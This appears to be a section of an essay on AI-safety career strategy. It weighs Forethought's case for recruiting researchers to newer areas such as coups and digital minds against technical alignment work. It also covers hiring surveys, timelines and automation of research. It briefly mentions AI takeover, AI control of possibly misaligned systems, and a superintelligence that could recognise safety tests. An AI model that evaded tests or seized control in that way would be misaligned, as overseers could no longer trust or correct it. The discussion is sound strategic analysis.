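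This evidence does not show a shortage of research generalists, because the Residency's organisers classed programme managers, recruiters and founders as generalists and considered researchers well supplied. They did not count philosophers or people who work across disciplines separately, so these could be scarce even while research posts in general attract plenty of applicants. The organisers also thought that an extra researcher now adds less than before, especially outside the top tenth, which counts slightly against Forethought's case for more researchers.

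Forethought's referral payments are weak evidence in the other direction. It offered £3,000 for an operations hire in 2026, compared with £5,000 for a research fellow and £10,000 for a senior research fellow in 2025. It may have offered more for researchers because good candidates are harder to find, or because it values those jobs more.

### Recruits who think alike

Even if there are enough candidates, they may be too similar. Effective altruists tend to think about outcomes and individuals, and Raymond D argued under MacAskill's forum post that this affects which problems they notice. For example, they treat concentration of power as a question about which person or group might seize it. Raymond D was also concerned with how AI will change culture, how power could move from individuals to structures that nobody designed, and what could count as a single AI's identity. A strongly utilitarian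 approach could make work on these questions worse, and many recruits who shared it could distort the discussion even if each of them was reasonable and honest.

Wei Dai objected to a different trait, the unusual altruism of the people effective altruism attracts. He is sceptical of the philosopher Peter Singer's view that a stranger's interests matter as much as one's own, and he regards unusual altruism as a sign of too much confidence in one contested moral view. He made an exception for people like MacAskill who discuss their own uncertainty. He thought this overconfidence does little harm in many causes, and may even help, but is risky in a field that depends on good philosophical judgement. He also worried that people would conclude they had to be especially altruistic to find these problems interesting.

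MacAskill sees much of the same outlook as an advantage, writing that the newer areas particularly benefit from people who are ethically serious, concerned with scale, "broadly cosmopolitan" and willing to make personal sacrifices. The two views are compatible up to a point, since commitment may lead someone to leave a safe career for a field with few jobs, while doubt is more useful once they are trying to decide what rights a digital mind should have.

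A Forethought researcher made a related complaint in an online discussion of the 2025 vacancies. The researcher thought that much of the team's work relied on a narrow set of ideas about how AI will develop, and that colleagues tended to reason in terms of welfare and utility functions. They seemed to know more about analytic philosophy, economic modelling and effective altruism's style of research than about machine learning, cognitive science, culture or practical policy. The researcher admitted to not remembering everyone's background, and a colleague replied that the team was more varied, with people who had studied history or done empirical machine learning. The colleague agreed that the team leaned towards judging things by their effects on welfare, but said its members often would not endorse this on reflection.

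They disagreed more about how far a new hire's outlook could differ from their own. One participant thought it would be frustrating to hire people who see AI as a "normal technology", whose effects depend mainly on how society deploys it, but would have liked them to visit for a week or so. Another had a shortlist of exciting candidates that included someone who does not expect an intelligence explosion. The same participant thought that continental philosophers, at least some researchers on the social side of AI, and academics focused on journal publications would often fit badly. Forethought is open to many subjects, but some of its staff want people who already reason in a fairly similar way to them.

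MacAskill concedes in the post that nobody would design effective altruism for this purpose, but he thinks changing it is more promising than founding another movement. He also replies that almost nobody else is doing the work. Neither point settles whom Forethought should hire next, and its usual methods favour people it already knows how to reach. The referral form lists LessWrong commenters as possible candidates, and the operations advert lists familiarity with effective altruism's norms as a plus. The visiting posts may be the easiest remedy, since a legal historian or a critic of the intelligence explosion could spend three months there without either side committing to more.

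## The case for putting technical work first

Somebody could accept nearly every entry on Forethought's list of grand challenges and still want the next talented recruit to work on alignment. If a misaligned superintelligence takes control, nobody gets to solve the other problems, and if an aligned one arrives first, it can help with most of them. Technical safety researchers can also run experiments that quickly show when an idea is wrong, and they can learn from experienced researchers. The newer subjects have few such experiments or experienced researchers, and if superintelligence is only a few years away, there may be no time to develop them.

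### Whether superintelligence settles the rest

RobertM of Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, made the central argument in a comment on MacAskill's forum post. He thinks AI takeover is much more likely than MacAskill does, but says this isn't the main source of their disagreement. He expects that once superintelligence exists, people will almost inevitably stop steering events, whether the outcome is good or bad. Work in most of the areas on MacAskill's list would then matter only if it helped produce a friendly superintelligence.

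His view still leaves work for philosophers. He thinks people who share it, but worry less about takeover, should want someone to study whether animals could go on suffering far into the future under a friendly superintelligence. He expects that work to start as philosophy, for example by asking whether terrible outcomes would be allowed under "coherent extrapolated volition", an old proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. RobertM also works on AI tools for reasoning and coordination, which are on MacAskill's list, but he does this to improve humanity's chances of getting through the transition at all.

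How much RobertM has to disagree with depends largely on what "friendly" means. In the coups described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the plotters end up controlling the superintelligence. If a system that serves a dictator doesn't count as friendly, then preventing coups is part of getting a friendly one, and the disagreement is smaller.

Another commenter, Sharmake, made a narrower case against studying gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI systems that are only roughly aligned. Sharmake thinks that situation is unstable because either the systems seek power and take it, or automated alignment research soon makes them serve the people they answer to almost perfectly. But a would-be dictator needs perfectly obedient systems, so the second outcome makes it more important to decide whom AI systems serve.

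The commenter calebp told RobertM that work on democracy, persuasion and coups was probably more useful at the margin than alignment work for getting through an intelligence explosion. This view depended less on the odds of catastrophe than on how the explosion unfolded. calebp would find the case for concentrating on alignment more convincing if AI systems jumped to superintelligence before they could do any useful work on coordination, defence or strategy.

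MacAskill conceded in the post that his argument might look very weak to someone who thought takeover very likely. Ord replied that MacAskill had conceded too much. In Ord's example, there is a 90% chance of takeover, and a 90% chance that a civilisation that avoids takeover squanders most of the future's value. The chance of a near-best future is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Solving either problem completely raises it to 10%. Halving both risks raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or 30.25%, and would probably be easier than solving one completely.

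MacAskill agreed, but said he had been imagining someone who expected a 90% chance of takeover and a 50% loss of value from everything else. The table compares the two examples. Ord's column shows the chance of a near-best future, and MacAskill's shows expected value as a share of the best possible value.

| What people achieve | Ord's example | MacAskill's example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 5% |
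| Solve takeover completely | 10% | 50% |
| Halve both problems | 30.25% | 41.25% |
| Halve takeover risk only | 5.5% | 27.5% |
| Halve the other loss only | 5.5% | 7.5% |

The last two rows, which Ord and MacAskill did not work out, are the most useful for deciding where one more person should work. The arithmetic supports the mixed strategy both men were defending, but it gives much weaker support for sending the next recruit away from technical safety. In MacAskill's example, halving takeover risk alone adds 22.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for halving the other loss alone. The ratio is the same for the small improvements one person might make. Removing a hundredth of the loss adds 0.45 points for takeover risk and 0.05 for the other loss.

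The other areas could make up that ninefold difference because fewer people work on them. If the value of an extra person is inversely proportional to the number already working on a problem, the other areas are the better choice when they have less than a ninth as many people. Lizka guessed that they had about 50, while fellowships for AI safety researchers expected to offer at least 2,000 places in 2026 alone, so the gap may be wide enough. But this assumes that the same amount of effort would solve the same share of either problem, which nobody has shown.

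MacAskill's estimates favour the other areas far more than his example does. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note he wrote with Mia Taylor, he expects a future without takeover to have only about 4–7% of the value of a near-best one, depending on when AI research becomes fully automated. Taylor's figures are 14–27%. If the value is 5%, closing a hundredth of the gap between that future and a near-best one would do about twice as much good as removing a hundredth of the takeover risk, even if takeover were 90% likely.

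The largest loss in his estimate comes from people's values. He gives only a 14–20% chance that enough of the people with power will have values that, after good reflection, would lead to a near-best future. Nobody knows how to raise that chance, so reducing this problem by 1% may be much harder than reducing the takeover risk by 1%.

RobertM puts little probability on futures that lose between 10% and 90% of their potential. MacAskill and Taylor also assume that near-best futures hold almost all the expected value, so both sides expect outcomes near one extreme or the other. But RobertM thinks a friendly superintelligence would achieve most of the possible value, while MacAskill thinks that even a civilisation that avoids takeover will usually fall far short of that.

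### Who can do the work, and who can teach it

The commenter cb worried that newcomers may do harm in a field with few mentors, and that the people suited to it are also valuable in safety and governance. These worries apply however large the problems are. cb also suspected that people in effective altruism, cb included, overrate speculative philosophy because they tend to enjoy it. After trying to correct for this, cb was less sure that the newer areas were so important.

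Mentors are scarce in technical safety too. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety. They described a field with many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations therefore prefer people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust. An inexperienced recruit could struggle to contribute in either field, though in technical safety an experiment can at least show that an idea doesn't work.

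For experienced people, the shortage strengthens cb's case. If a senior safety researcher leaves to study digital minds, the technical field loses both their research and the juniors they would have trained.

MacAskill has reported evidence that safety needs the people he wants to work elsewhere. He told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that some readers of a draft of his post objected that the qualities he was looking for also matter for alignment. The hard problem in alignment is to align a superintelligence that may recognise every test and do the equivalent of millions of years of reasoning. Some safety researchers told him that people who keep this problem in mind contribute much more than those who treat safety as a job.

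In the post, MacAskill gives information security and AI control (getting useful work safely from systems that may be misaligned) as examples of valuable work that someone recognised as important when almost nobody was doing it. A commenter called spra thought the field still needed more of this judgement, because a lot of money was going into interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, despite serious doubts that it would reduce existential risk much. A research generalist could therefore help technical safety by comparing its research directions, without moving to a newer subject.

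### How much time is left

MacAskill thinks urgency counts against technical safety when the recruits are students. In October 2025, he assumed that a typical university group member is 20 and needs three years before contributing much to AI safety, which meant starting in 2028 at the earliest. That left a few years of useful work in his median forecast, but almost none if AI arrived sooner, which is when extra technical researchers would matter most. By the same calculation, a student who is 20 in December 2026 would start at the end of 2029.

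He argues that many of the other areas will still matter after alignment has succeeded or failed for good, and that they matter more if AI comes later, because takeover is then less likely. He thought the argument was not yet decisive but would get stronger over the following couple of years. But he doesn't estimate how long a student needs to become useful on AI rights or space law, which leaves a gap in the argument. Training in philosophy or law often takes longer than three years, and these fields have fewer people to learn from.

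MacAskill also took seriously the reply that student safety groups were booming, and that a university with an effective altruism group instead of a safety group would miss out on that growth. His best guess was that universities should have both, with shared events, and that safety groups should cover more of the newer topics.

The January 2026 note by MacAskill and Taylor treats timing more carefully. It compares three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and asks how much good a given effort would do in each. They call this "leverage" and leave aside how likely each scenario is. For the two kinds of work, it depends on different things:

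- Work against takeover is worth the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future if people avoid takeover.
- Work to improve the future is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

Both authors estimate that a future without takeover is worth most in the 2035 scenario. Taylor's figures for 2027, 2035 and 2045 are 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and MacAskill's are 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. (Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, but the order stays the same.) Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

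Forethought finds it plausible that researchers who already know the field and can start at once would meet that condition, and recommends that they focus on the shorter timelines. It suggests that funders focus on dates closer to 2035, because large sums take time to spend well. Work on improving the future probably has the most leverage if full automation is ten or more years away, when humanity is more likely to avoid an AI takeover. So Forethought agrees with its critics that a machine-learning researcher who is ready to work on alignment should probably do so.

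The advice for everyone else is less certain. With more time, people would understand the problems better, but those who care about them could have less influence, particularly if governments take over AI projects or China moves ahead. The authors admit that if they had made their estimates on another day, the short scenario might have come out as the most valuable.

Their broad category also includes subjects that may differ in urgency. Taylor estimates that if the United States is the dominant power, its risk of a coup is 22% in the 2027 scenario and 7% in the 2045 one. Work on coups may therefore be more urgent than work on, say, political rights for digital minds, even though both count as improving the future.

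### Which work AI takes over first

A recruit with several years of training ahead also has to consider what AI will be able to do by then. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI will automate a research task sooner if people can check the result cheaply, specify the task well and get quick feedback. It also helps if there is plenty of training data and the task does not combine many fields. On this basis Africa divides alignment research into four kinds of work, from the first to the last that AI is likely to take over:

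1. Specified technical execution, such as running a known test on a new model. In March 2026 Africa expected AI to do nearly all of this within 6 to 12 months.
2. Open-ended technical work within one field, such as designing a new test for flattery in AI systems.
3. Formalisation, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question. An example is defining "deceptive alignment" well enough to be confident that a test measures it.
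4. Conceptual and strategic judgement, such as deciding which research directions are worth pursuing.

Africa thinks formalisation is the main bottleneck. AI can suggest twenty definitions, which might roughly double a researcher's speed, but a person still has to judge which one captures the worry. Africa did not expect this to change within 18 months and advised against hiring people mainly to implement experiments.

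The evidence for the later stages is thin. Africa knew of no good benchmark for formalisation, and the main evidence that judgement will come last is that nobody had reported automating it. Africa also warned that AI might be able to learn good research taste from general reasoning, in which case the change could be sudden. Technical ability was already rising quickly. In March 2026 the best model solved 37.5% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, up from about 10% a few months earlier.

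Even if Africa is right, people with good judgement would not necessarily do more good outside alignment. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Forethought's Owen Cotton-Barratt separates empirical research from conceptual research, which is about what people are aiming for and how to achieve it. Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where he says that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science to him, but that some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate. Philosophers could be useful for conceptual alignment research.

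A commenter on the essay argued that AI might speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, however hard people work to automate both. Developers can judge capabilities research by objective measures, such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, but they can judge alignment only through human opinion, which may be wrong. If so, automation makes human work on alignment more urgent, especially the conceptual work that AI does worst.

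MacAskill uses automation to argue for improving effective altruism's culture. He expects billions of dollars in new donations. He also expects that once AI can fill a role, an organisation will be able to hire as much AI labour for it as it can afford, without a recruitment round. He thinks the bottleneck will then be "knowing how best to use those inputs". This is a good argument for bringing in people who can set priorities, but he doesn't claim that philosophers are better at this than engineers.

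Philosophers also do technical work that AI can take over. MacAskill told Wiblin that ChatGPT had been an enormous help with formal philosophy. He used it to work out the mathematics of a new theory in population ethics (the study of how to value futures with different people in them), which he could not have done with his own training alone. A philosopher whose main strength is formal proof may be no safer from automation than a programmer.

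### What employers ask for

Hiring surveys give the most direct evidence of demand for technical depth. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 report by MATS based on 31 interviews, found that the largest AI companies wanted experienced "Iterators" with machine-learning backgrounds to clear a backlog of experiments. Iterators are researchers who develop an existing research agenda by running experiments. Employers interviewed in late 2025 still strongly preferred Iterators and also wanted deeper machine-learning training.

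Staff who build safety measures into products at the leading AI companies have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. MATS Research reports that this takes senior engineering skills, which people usually learn over years in industry, and that nobody can study the work outside those companies. A philosopher could help decide what the model should refuse to do, but could not easily replace these engineers.

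Demand is moving in the direction Africa describes. Most of the technical organisations interviewed expected "Connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI does more of the experiments. Over two to five years, they expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution. Experienced engineers also benefit more from AI tools because they notice when code is badly designed. Ryan Kidd of MATS described a similar shift in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said Iterators had been in highest demand, but coding agents were starting to change this. In all these accounts, technical depth remains useful, but increasingly as a basis for judgement.

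Other surveys covered a wider range of jobs. In 2025 Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 leaders of organisations working to make AGI go well. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that the hardest people to find were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field. Several respondents said that, outside technical research, a short course or fellowship could teach a talented person enough about AI. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers mainly lacked people who could lead work independently, although engineering posts required technical depth.

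These surveys cannot show whether the next recruit would do more good in technical safety or in a newer field. They record what existing employers want, so they reveal little about fields with almost no employers. Eli Rose, who worked on grants at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of this work, commented under MacAskill's post that the team was open to funding projects in more of the newer areas than it received applications for. People able to start projects may therefore be scarcer than money in those areas, and they are also the people technical safety organisations find hardest to hire.
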